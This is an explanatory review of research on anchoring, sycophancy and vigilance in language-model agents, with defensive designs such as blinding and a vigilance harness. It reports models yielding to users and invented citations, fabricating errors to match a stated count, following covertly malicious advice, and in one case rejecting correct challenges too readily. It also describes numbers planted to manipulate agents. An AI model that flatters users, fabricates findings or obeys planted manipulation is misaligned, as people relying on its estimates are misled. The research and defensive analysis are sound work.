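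Preference training therefore doesn't push every model towards pleasing people. Its effect depends partly on what the feedback rewards, which fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favour correction on some prompts. But the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the study can't show how they differed from true base models.

Murthy and colleagues also instructed several commercial assistants to make the listener feel good. The assistants' choices were then best fit by a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on both informing the listener and actually making them feel good. The researchers suggest that this combination is a signature of sycophancy.

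The same approach could help explain why a model's cost estimate moves towards a manager's figure of two million. An experiment could separate the figure's effect as evidence about the cost from the model's tendency to give answers the manager would like. In one version of the prompt, the manager would guess with no stake in the answer, and in the other, the manager would hope for a low figure while admitting to knowing nothing about costs.

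### Telling evidence from compliance

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, took a similar approach to opinions. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a certain way or people considering an action moral. One prompt gave no opinion, another mentioned a named person who expected the outcome, and in a third the user expected it. The researchers argue that a model using the opinion only as evidence should treat the user's opinion much like the other person's.

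The table gives changes in log odds. The last column shows how the extra effect of the user would change a starting probability of 50 per cent.

| Model | Effect of another person's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
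| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Every model gave the user's opinion more weight than a stranger's, as the training hypothesis predicts, although the difference was small for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the extra weight may be reasonable, because a user who asks about a situation may know more about it than a named stranger. This justification is weak for the small Llama models, which gave the stranger's opinion almost no weight and the user's a great deal. The study did not compare the models with their base versions, so it can't show that training caused the difference.

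A user can also make clear that they have no knowledge behind their suggestion. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, the user wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and were almost certainly wrong, then named an option. Gemma-2-2b, a small assistant from Google, chose that option on 71 per cent of questions, compared with 14 per cent without the cue. A listener weighing evidence would have ignored the suggestion. A tendency to please the user could explain the result, but so could simple copying, and in Bose's anchoring experiment agreeable and sceptical personas made little difference.

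A proofreading experiment shows more clearly what a model does to accommodate a number. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 passages by learners of English, each with three to seven known errors. Yang told the models that a passage contained two more errors than it did, or two fewer, and asked them to list all the errors.

The two stated counts differed by four errors. In two GPT and two Claude models, the number of errors reported changed by 3.3 to 3.7, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. In two Gemini models, it changed by 0.1 to 0.2. But the Gemini models reported too few errors regardless of the count in the prompt, so their stability is not a sign of good judgement.

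A stated count is good evidence if it comes from someone who has checked the passage. A proofreader who has found one error and hears that there are six should look again, but should not invent the other five. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no count. When told there were six, it listed that error and five that did not exist, including spaces before punctuation marks.

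Inventing errors goes beyond accepting the stated count, because the model could have reported one error and added that it couldn't find the rest. But its instructions allowed only a list and a total, which may have led it to fill the list.

Yang also tested the effect of stating the correct count. On 83 of the passages, a score for reporting the right number of errors rose by 0.22 on average, while a score for making the right corrections rose by only 0.04. The correct count mostly helped the models report the right total and did little to help them locate the errors.

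A false count could still improve the answer. Without a count, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many, so a count that was two too high brought its total closer to the truth. In all six models, understating the count also improved a score for identifying the right errors. That score penalises false alarms more than omissions, and a shorter list probably left out the more doubtful errors.

Yang concludes that the experiment can't separate anchoring from imitation or following instructions. It would help to compare a prompt mentioning that a colleague counted six errors but might be wrong with one asking for a list of six errors. A model weighing evidence shouldn't invent errors in either case, and should report six more often when the colleague is an experienced editor than when the number came from a die roll.

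### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers can begin with models whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared such copies of OLMo 3 7B and found that the overall measure of bias rose from 35.8 per cent after instruction tuning to 46.2 after preference training and 51.5 after final reinforcement learning. Running Owusu and Feldman's prompts on the same copies would show at which stage anchoring changes.

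It would not show why, because each stage uses different data and a different method. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) illustrates how much the data can matter. OLMo 3.1 32B acquired a bias towards harmless options during preference training on comparisons of chat responses. A related model went through the same stages, but its preference training used comparisons of reasoning, and it did not acquire the bias.

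To isolate people's preferences, researchers could make four versions of the same base model:

1. One learns only from a few hundred generic assistant examples.
2. Another also learns from ordinary human comparisons of responses.
3. A third learns from the same comparisons, except that the researchers replace every pair in which one answer is closer than the other to a number in the prompt.
4. The last learns from comparisons that always favour the answer closer to the prompt's number, to confirm that training of this kind can change anchoring.

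The third version is the most important because it removes only the proposed cause from preference training. If models learn to follow numbers from people's choices, the second version should anchor more than the third.

| Explanation | Base model | Generic examples only | Ordinary comparisons | Number-related comparisons replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences create the habit | Little pull | Little pull | Strong pull | Little pull |
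| Human preferences strengthen an existing habit | Clear pull | Clear pull | Stronger pull | About the same as with generic examples |
| The habit comes from ordinary text | Clear pull | Clear pull, now also in chat format | Little further change | Little further change |

The existing results for base models already make the first row unlikely. The experiment would mainly distinguish the other two.

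The test questions should concern quantities that the models know roughly, and the prompts should attribute the same number to a random device, a stranger, the user or a reliable reference work. Training that improved pragmatic inference would increase the number's influence on the models' estimates when it came from the reference work but not when it came from the random device. Training that taught models to please users would increase the influence of the user's number even when the user admitted to having picked it at random.

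Researchers would need to test each version in both plain text and chat format, with several random seeds. They should also compare the versions on questions where both were equally confident before seeing the anchor. Otherwise, training that only made a model more confident could look like training that taught it to resist anchors.

Testing whether base models learn to anchor from cooperative writers would require training small models from scratch. One would learn from ordinary text, and another from the same text with the numbers in questions replaced by random ones. If cooperative writing is the source, the second model should anchor much less. If it anchors just as much, a general tendency to repeat recent numbers would be the better explanation.

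## Building an agent that separates informative numbers from planted ones

Developers increasingly use language models as agents to carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel on a user's behalf. An agent reads numbers from sellers, websites and other agents, many of which benefit from shifting its estimate. It therefore can't assume, as Grice's listener does, that a speaker is trying to help. But if it ignored every speaker with a stake in the numbers, it would lose most prices and sales figures.

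### When the speaker wants to move the estimate

In the lecture example, a listener who guessed that 100 people had attended heard 120 from an honest, informed speaker and moved to 110. Suppose the speaker is instead selling advertising at next year's lecture, and the listener knows that he adds 20 to every figure. A quoted 120 then means that the seller's own figure was 100. That agrees with the listener's guess, so the estimate stays at 100. In general,

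estimate = own guess + weight × (number − expected inflation − own guess)

With the same weight of one half, a quoted 140 gives 110, and a quoted 100 gives 90 even though it matches the listener's guess. Once the listener subtracts the 20, the seller's numbers are as informative as an honest speaker's.

The anchoring index is also the same, at 0.5, because the estimates after 100 and 140 differ by 20. A listener who forgot to subtract the inflation would make every estimate 10 too high but still have an index of 0.5, so you can't detect that mistake from the index.

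A speaker's interest in the outcome makes a number less useful mainly by making its error harder to predict, since listeners seldom know the inflation exactly. If sellers add 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the variance of the inflation is added to that of the seller's ordinary error. The weight on the quoted number falls to 400 ÷ (400 + 400 + 400), or one third, and a quoted 140 should raise the estimate only to 107. If the standard deviation of the inflation is 60, the weight is 0.09 and the estimate should be 102.

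Someone who plants a number chooses it for its effect, regardless of the truth. The random device in the earlier example also produced numbers unrelated to the truth, but a planter can pick a believable one. When the listener thought the device and the informed speaker were equally likely to be the source, 140 moved the estimate further than either 120 or 160 did, so a planter who knew this would choose 140.

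The listener can allow for that. If half of all numbers come from informed speakers and half from planters who pick a number between 130 and 150, the probability that a quoted 140 is informed falls from 0.51 to about 0.09, and the estimate should rise only to 102. An agent that screens out only absurd numbers will miss the planted ones that could do the most harm.

### When a weak argument counts against the speaker

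A biased speaker's evidence can also move a sensible listener the other way. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may become more inclined to acquit, since a prosecutor with something better would have used it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* explains it by extending the Rational Speech Act framework to speakers who want to persuade:

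value of a remark = how well it informs + β × how well it persuades

Here β is the strength of the speaker's interest, and a neutral speaker has a β of 0.

The paper tests this with a game called the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge has to decide whether their average length is more than 5 inches. A contestant who can see all the sticks shows the judge one of them, and wins if the judge decides that the average is more than 5 inches.

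Suppose the stick is 6 inches long. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four should average about 5 inches, which makes the overall average 5.2. If the contestant picked the longest, the other four are between 1 and 6 inches and should average about 3.5, which makes the overall average 4. The same stick supports the contestant's claim in one case and undermines it in the other.

The 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then acted as judges. When they saw a stick only an inch beyond the midpoint, the 485 who had expected the strongest available evidence had an average belief in the contestant's claim of 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238 averaged 50.1.

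The researchers measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought. But the length of the stick alone can't explain the difference, because both groups saw equally weak evidence.

A house buyer's agent could use the same reasoning. Suppose a seller asks $350,000 and mentions that a similar house nearby sold for $300,000. If the seller picked the highest of all the recent sales, $300,000 is closer to a ceiling than to a typical price. The inference fails if the seller knows of only one sale. The paper makes a similar point about faint praise, which counts against someone only when the speaker would have known of better things to mention if there were any.

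### Weighing intentions and incentives together

Epistemic vigilance is a listener's assessment of whether a source is competent and honest and whether its message is credible. Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, developed a Bayesian model of the part that concerns motives. It assumes that a speaker tends to recommend whatever has the highest joint reward:

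joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The speaker's benevolence, λ, ranges from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The listener infers from the recommendation how good the option probably is.

As an illustration, suppose a credit card is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to the listener, and the speaker may earn a referral bonus worth 1. The speaker recommends either this card or another that is worth nothing to anyone, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of 4 × joint reward. After the speaker recommends the card, the listener should believe that it is good with these probabilities:

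| Speaker | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.3) | 61% | 51% |
| Friend (λ = 0.9) | 66% | 62% |

The bonus gives the stranger a good reason to recommend even a bad card, so the stranger's recommendation is almost worthless as evidence. The bonus influences the friend less, because the friend cares mostly about the listener.

Oktar and colleagues asked 626 American adults to judge recommendations from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who earned a bonus of between nothing and $1,000. Other scenarios concerned houses and medicines. Across the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive, correlations between people's average judgements and the model's predictions ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. The researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to the same data, so we should expect some of that agreement.

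In their second experiment, with 555 people, a larger incentive increased trust when speaker and listener shared the payoff, as the model predicts. An agent that simply distrusts anyone who stands to gain would get such cases wrong. For instance, a builder who has to pay for any overrun has a strong incentive to estimate the cost accurately.

### How models respond to motivated advice

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a task in which two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in their pictures. The second player's picture was harder but had the same answer. After making an initial guess, the second player saw a number from the first and could revise the guess. That number was either advice or the first player's actual answer, which the second player had secretly observed.

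GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, moved further towards the secretly observed answer than towards the advice, and further when the players shared the reward than when they competed. Both differences make sense, because a rival may give misleading advice but has no reason to write down a false answer in private. But a chain of thought made the models move further in every condition, and in three of four cases they went more than 60 per cent of the way to the other player's number, compared with about 35 per cent for people.

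Wu and colleagues then gave models the scenarios about credit cards, houses and medicines. They asked each model to rate how much it trusted the speakers and how much the incentives mattered, then compared its judgements with what the rational model predicts from those ratings. The correlation between judgements and predictions was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four leading models of the time. It was lower for reasoning models, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

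The results were much worse on 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos with the brand names removed. The correlation was below 0.2 for all three models, whichever prompt they received, and was usually lower for the longest transcripts than for the shortest. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31.

This drop may exaggerate the problem. The speakers in the controlled scenarios ranged from strangers to partners, whereas every sponsored video features a stranger who earns money from it. If trust and incentives varied less between videos, the correlation would fall even in a model that reasoned equally well. The transcripts also described the products, so the models had other grounds for their ratings. But the added sentence contained no new facts, so its success suggests that the models had been neglecting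 motives they could have considered.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six newer models on tasks with a right answer: finding a safe download among risky websites, choosing the best deal from listings that included a scam, and selecting a code change that would fix a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the solution and gave advice at each step, under secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

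The models succeeded about 71 per cent of the time without advice. Helpful advice raised their success rate by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

When asked to rate each suggestion from −1 to 1, the same models gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate advice but trust it too readily to do so unless asked. That is plausible, but these are averages, and a model could still misjudge many individual suggestions. The study also used only 24 tasks, none of which asked for a numerical estimate.

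### Telling good judgement from stubbornness

A model that never accepts bad advice may be able to tell that the advice is bad, or it may reject all advice. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory to distinguish these possibilities in seven models. They first found questions that each model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered incorrectly. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer where the model was right, and for the right answer where it was wrong.

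Call the share of right challenges that a model accepts H and the share of wrong ones F. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A sensitivity of 0 means the model yields equally often whether the user is right or wrong. A negative response bias means it generally tends to yield, and a positive one means it tends not to.

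When the user simply disagreed, Ministral 3 3B, a small open model from Mistral, yielded to 89.6 per cent of right challenges and 74.0 per cent of wrong ones. The z values are 1.26 and 0.64, which give a sensitivity of 0.62 and a response bias of −0.95. The model corrects most of its mistakes, but mainly because it yields to most challenges, right or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna yielded to 46.0 per cent of right challenges and 4.0 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.64 and a response bias of 0.92.

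Which agent is more useful also depends on how often its users are right. The table shows how many final answers are correct after 100 challenges, assuming an agent that doesn't yield keeps its original answer.

| Share of challenges that are right | Never yields | Always yields | Ministral 3 3B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 39 | 86 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 58 | 71 |
| 80% | 20 | 80 | 77 | 56 |

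GPT-6 Luna is far better than Ministral at telling right challenges from wrong ones, but it is so reluctant to yield that it would do worse with users who are usually right. So a developer needs to measure both how well a model tells right challenges from wrong ones and how readily it yields, and to estimate how often the agent's users will be right.

Citations were particularly effective at changing answers. In one condition, the user named a textbook without reporting what it contained. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. This made five of the seven models more likely to yield than plain disagreement did, and four worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 yielded to 97 per cent of wrong challenges that came with a citation, compared with 55 per cent without. A model that recognised the real textbooks should have found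 this condition easier. More forceful wording made little difference.

Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents, with a policy against changing an account's email address unless the system confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never broke the policy, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned at least 96 per cent of its correct answers under pressure. One difference is that the support agents had an explicit rule and a trustworthy report from the system, so they didn't have to decide whether the customer was honest. But all the conversations concerned the same kind of request, and few real decisions come with such a clear test.

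### A procedure for using a number

An agent that has to make an estimate could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the quantity in a separate call that leaves out the number, and repeat the call to see how much the answers vary.
2. Record who supplied the number and what they gain if the estimate moves.
3. Look for a check that doesn't depend on that source.
4. Subtract any expected inflation, weight the result by its reliability and update the estimate.
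5. Swap the number for another and see whether the estimate moves as far as it should.

Suppose a buyer's agent estimates that a house is worth $300,000, with a standard deviation of $30,000. The seller's documents contain a valuation of $360,000. The agent can't find an independent valuation, but records show that sellers' valuations in the area exceed the eventual price by $30,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $40,000. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the weight on the seller's valuation is 900 ÷ (900 + 1,600), or 0.36, and the new estimate is 300 + 0.36 × (360 − 30 − 300), or about 311. If the seller's valuation were $330,000 instead, the new estimate should be $300,000.

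Each of these steps can go wrong. Estimating first requires a measure of the agent's uncertainty, and its stated confidence may not be a useful one. Basta and colleagues found that models mostly reported confidence between 83 and 99 even when their answers were wrong. The spread of repeated answers is a better guide, but a model can give much the same wrong answer each time.

The agent's own estimate can then become an anchor. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it a chance to reconsider, usually after advice from another model. It changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. Some of that gap is probably chance, since a model that is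 guessing will sometimes guess differently if it can't see its first answer. But seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it, even though its earlier choice was not new evidence. Having a program store the first estimate outside the prompt is safer.

An agent can't rely on a document's own description of its source, because anyone who plants a number can also write "independent valuation" beside it. The software that fetches the document should record the source instead. Knowing that a speaker is biased is of limited use without knowing by how much. In the lecture example, where the seller has added 20 and the right estimate is 100, a listener who subtracts 40 estimates 90 and one who subtracts nothing estimates 110, so both are off by 10. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, reports early signs that listeners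 who partly understand a speaker's intent may do worse than those who ignore it.

A check can seem independent when it isn't. If two websites copy the seller's valuation, the agent has still seen only one valuation. In the lecture example, a listener who heard an honest speaker's 120 twice and mistook it for two separate counts would move to 113 instead of 110. A citation that the agent can't open makes the speaker's claim more convincing without providing a check on it.

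Models also update unreliably. Kumaran and colleagues told the model how accurate the adviser was, so they could calculate how much its confidence should have changed. By that standard, the model gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer relative to advice that supported it. Claude showed a different fault in the T-shirt experiment, where it usually either kept its own price or adopted the user's.

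A few lines of code can do the arithmetic correctly, but they need inputs such as the average inflation of $30,000. Without records of past sales, that figure is a guess. Records can also go out of date, because sellers who learn that agents subtract $30,000 have a reason to add more.

Swapping the number shows how strongly the estimate depends on it, but not whether the agent has corrected for any exaggeration in it, as the seller in the lecture example showed. The test should therefore include a version with no number, and another that changes the stated source to measure source selectivity. A swapped number may also contradict other details in the document, such as a stated price per square metre, and make the agent suspicious for a reason that wouldn't arise in normal use.

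### Blinding the agent to the number

Leaving the number out of the prompt is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, showed this for decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the answers Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 gave with and without the person's race or gender in the prompt.

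| | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The figures are average differences in the log odds of answering "yes", so a larger figure means an answer further from the truly blind one, which the model gives without the information. The instructions reduced some of the systematic favouring of particular groups, but they left individual answers further from the blind ones than no instruction did. This was true even when the model was shown an edited version of the case and asked to consider only that version.

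Christian and Mazor then let each model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. When the copy received a correctly edited case, the models mostly accepted its answer, and their decisions were closer to the blind ones than with any instruction. The models used the copy less well on their own. GPT-4.1 consulted it in only 24 per cent of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and Qwen often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. So a developer should build the blind call into the agent rather than let the model decide whether to make it.

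The models also sometimes overruled the copy. In disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict 83 per cent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. An agent that pleases its user in this way might also abandon a blind cost estimate that is higher than the user hoped.

Christian and Mazor did not test numerical estimates, but blinding should work for them if the editing also removes figures that reveal the number, such as monthly payments calculated from a price. A seller's valuation usually deserves some influence on the estimate, unlike race and gender in a loan decision, which should have none. Blinding therefore suits the agent's first estimate, but an agent that stops there gives the valuation no weight.

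### Demanding evidence before changing an answer

Basta and colleagues tested an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. Under this instruction, the model should recheck an answer when faced with insistence, claimed expertise or other people's agreement, but change it only if the recheck or a specific, sound argument supports the change.

With the instruction, Llama 3.3 70B yielded less often to users who claimed authority. The rate fell from 97 to 11 per cent when the user was wrong, and from 99 to 38 per cent when the user was right. If nine in ten of those users were right, the agent would finish with about 43 correct answers out of 100, down from 89 without the instruction. If only two in ten were right, it would finish with 79, up from 22.

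The instruction made GPT-6 Luna yield less often to everyone, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had little effect on how often Ministral 3 3B yielded. Only Llama got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, partly because it had previously yielded to nearly everyone. Even with the instruction, Llama accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers that came with an invented citation.

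This approach would be especially hard to apply to numbers. A model can often check a user's answer to a mathematics problem by reworking it, but it can't work out last year's sales by reasoning. The instruction makes an exception for facts that only the user could know about their own situation, which the model is told to accept. The model would then accept the sales figure, but an agent that applied the same exception to a seller would also accept a rival offer the seller had invented.

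### Scoring the adviser

Robinson and colleagues' vigilance harness is a program that runs the model in three separate calls. One works out which action the adviser is recommending. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the adviser's words, so a persuasive message can't affect the rating. The third chooses an action with no advice at all. The program then updates λ, which here measures how useful the adviser seems to be. For a rating v,

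likelihood that the adviser is helpful = (1 + v) ÷ 2

new λ = old λ + 0.5 × |v| × (updated probability that the adviser is helpful − old λ)

The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the updated probability from the likelihood and the old λ. It follows the adviser if λ is greater than τ, the model's estimated success rate without advice. Otherwise, it uses the model's own choice.

Suppose τ is 0.71 and λ starts at 0.5. The first suggestion gets a rating of 0.54, the average for helpful advice. The updated probability that the adviser is helpful is 0.77, and λ rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54 × 0.27, or about 0.57. This is still below 0.71, so the agent keeps its own choice. In a single-decision task, it would follow the adviser against its own judgement only after a rating above about 0.9.

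Consistent with this caution, the harness raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 percentage points but lowered it under helpful advice by 17.2. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success by 18.1 points under malicious advice and lowered it by 15.6 under helpful advice. The first two columns below apply these changes to the average success rates, and the last column combines the two for a setting in which one adviser in ten is malicious.

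| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser | One in ten malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31% | 91% | 85% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% | 73% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% | 73% |
| No advice | 71% | 71% | 71% |

On these averages, the harness keeps less than 3 of the 20 points that good advice had added, although Robinson and colleagues write that it retains the benefit of good advice. Most of the time it seems to return the agent to what it would have done alone. They attribute the loss to the models' high success rates without advice, which are hard for any adviser to improve on.

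The design is still useful for numbers because it hides the adviser's wording from the call that evaluates the advice and records why the agent accepted or rejected it. An agent that estimates quantities also doesn't have to choose between its own answer and the adviser's. It could use λ as the probability that the speaker is informed and move part of the way toward the adviser's number, as the listener in the lecture example does.

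### What it costs to ignore every number

An agent that ignores every number is safe from planted ones but loses the benefit of informative ones. In the lecture example, the listener's own guess has a standard deviation of 20, so its average squared error is 400. Averaging it with an honest speaker's number halves that error to 200. If a planter instead names a number 40 above the listener's guess, and the listener averages the two in the same way, the estimate rises by 20 and the average squared error becomes 800.

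A listener who can't tell planted numbers from honest ones should therefore trust every number if fewer than a third are planted and ignore them all if more are. Robinson and colleagues' averages happen to give nearly the same threshold. An agent with no defence does better than one that receives no advice as long as fewer than about 33 per cent of advisers are malicious. A listener who can separate the two kinds of number, even imperfectly, can do better than either policy.

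Watson and Morgan note in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* that people in experiments often underuse helpful answers from other people. In their two-player task, competition favoured dishonest advice and reduced the influence of what the other player supplied, which suggests that this caution is at least partly a response to incentives. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that people bring this caution from everyday life, where too much trust can do serious harm, into experiments where they would earn more by taking more advice.

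A developer can decide how cautious an agent should be based on where it will work and how much harm a mistake could do. An agent that reads a company's own sales records will meet few planted numbers and should use most of what it finds, while one that reads marketplace listings will meet many more and needs to discount them. If a single planted figure could trigger a large payment that the user can't reverse, the agent should refuse to pay until it has an independent check, as the customer-support agents did before changing an email address. For a rough forecast that someone will review, the agent should usually give some weight to a plausible number from an interested source.
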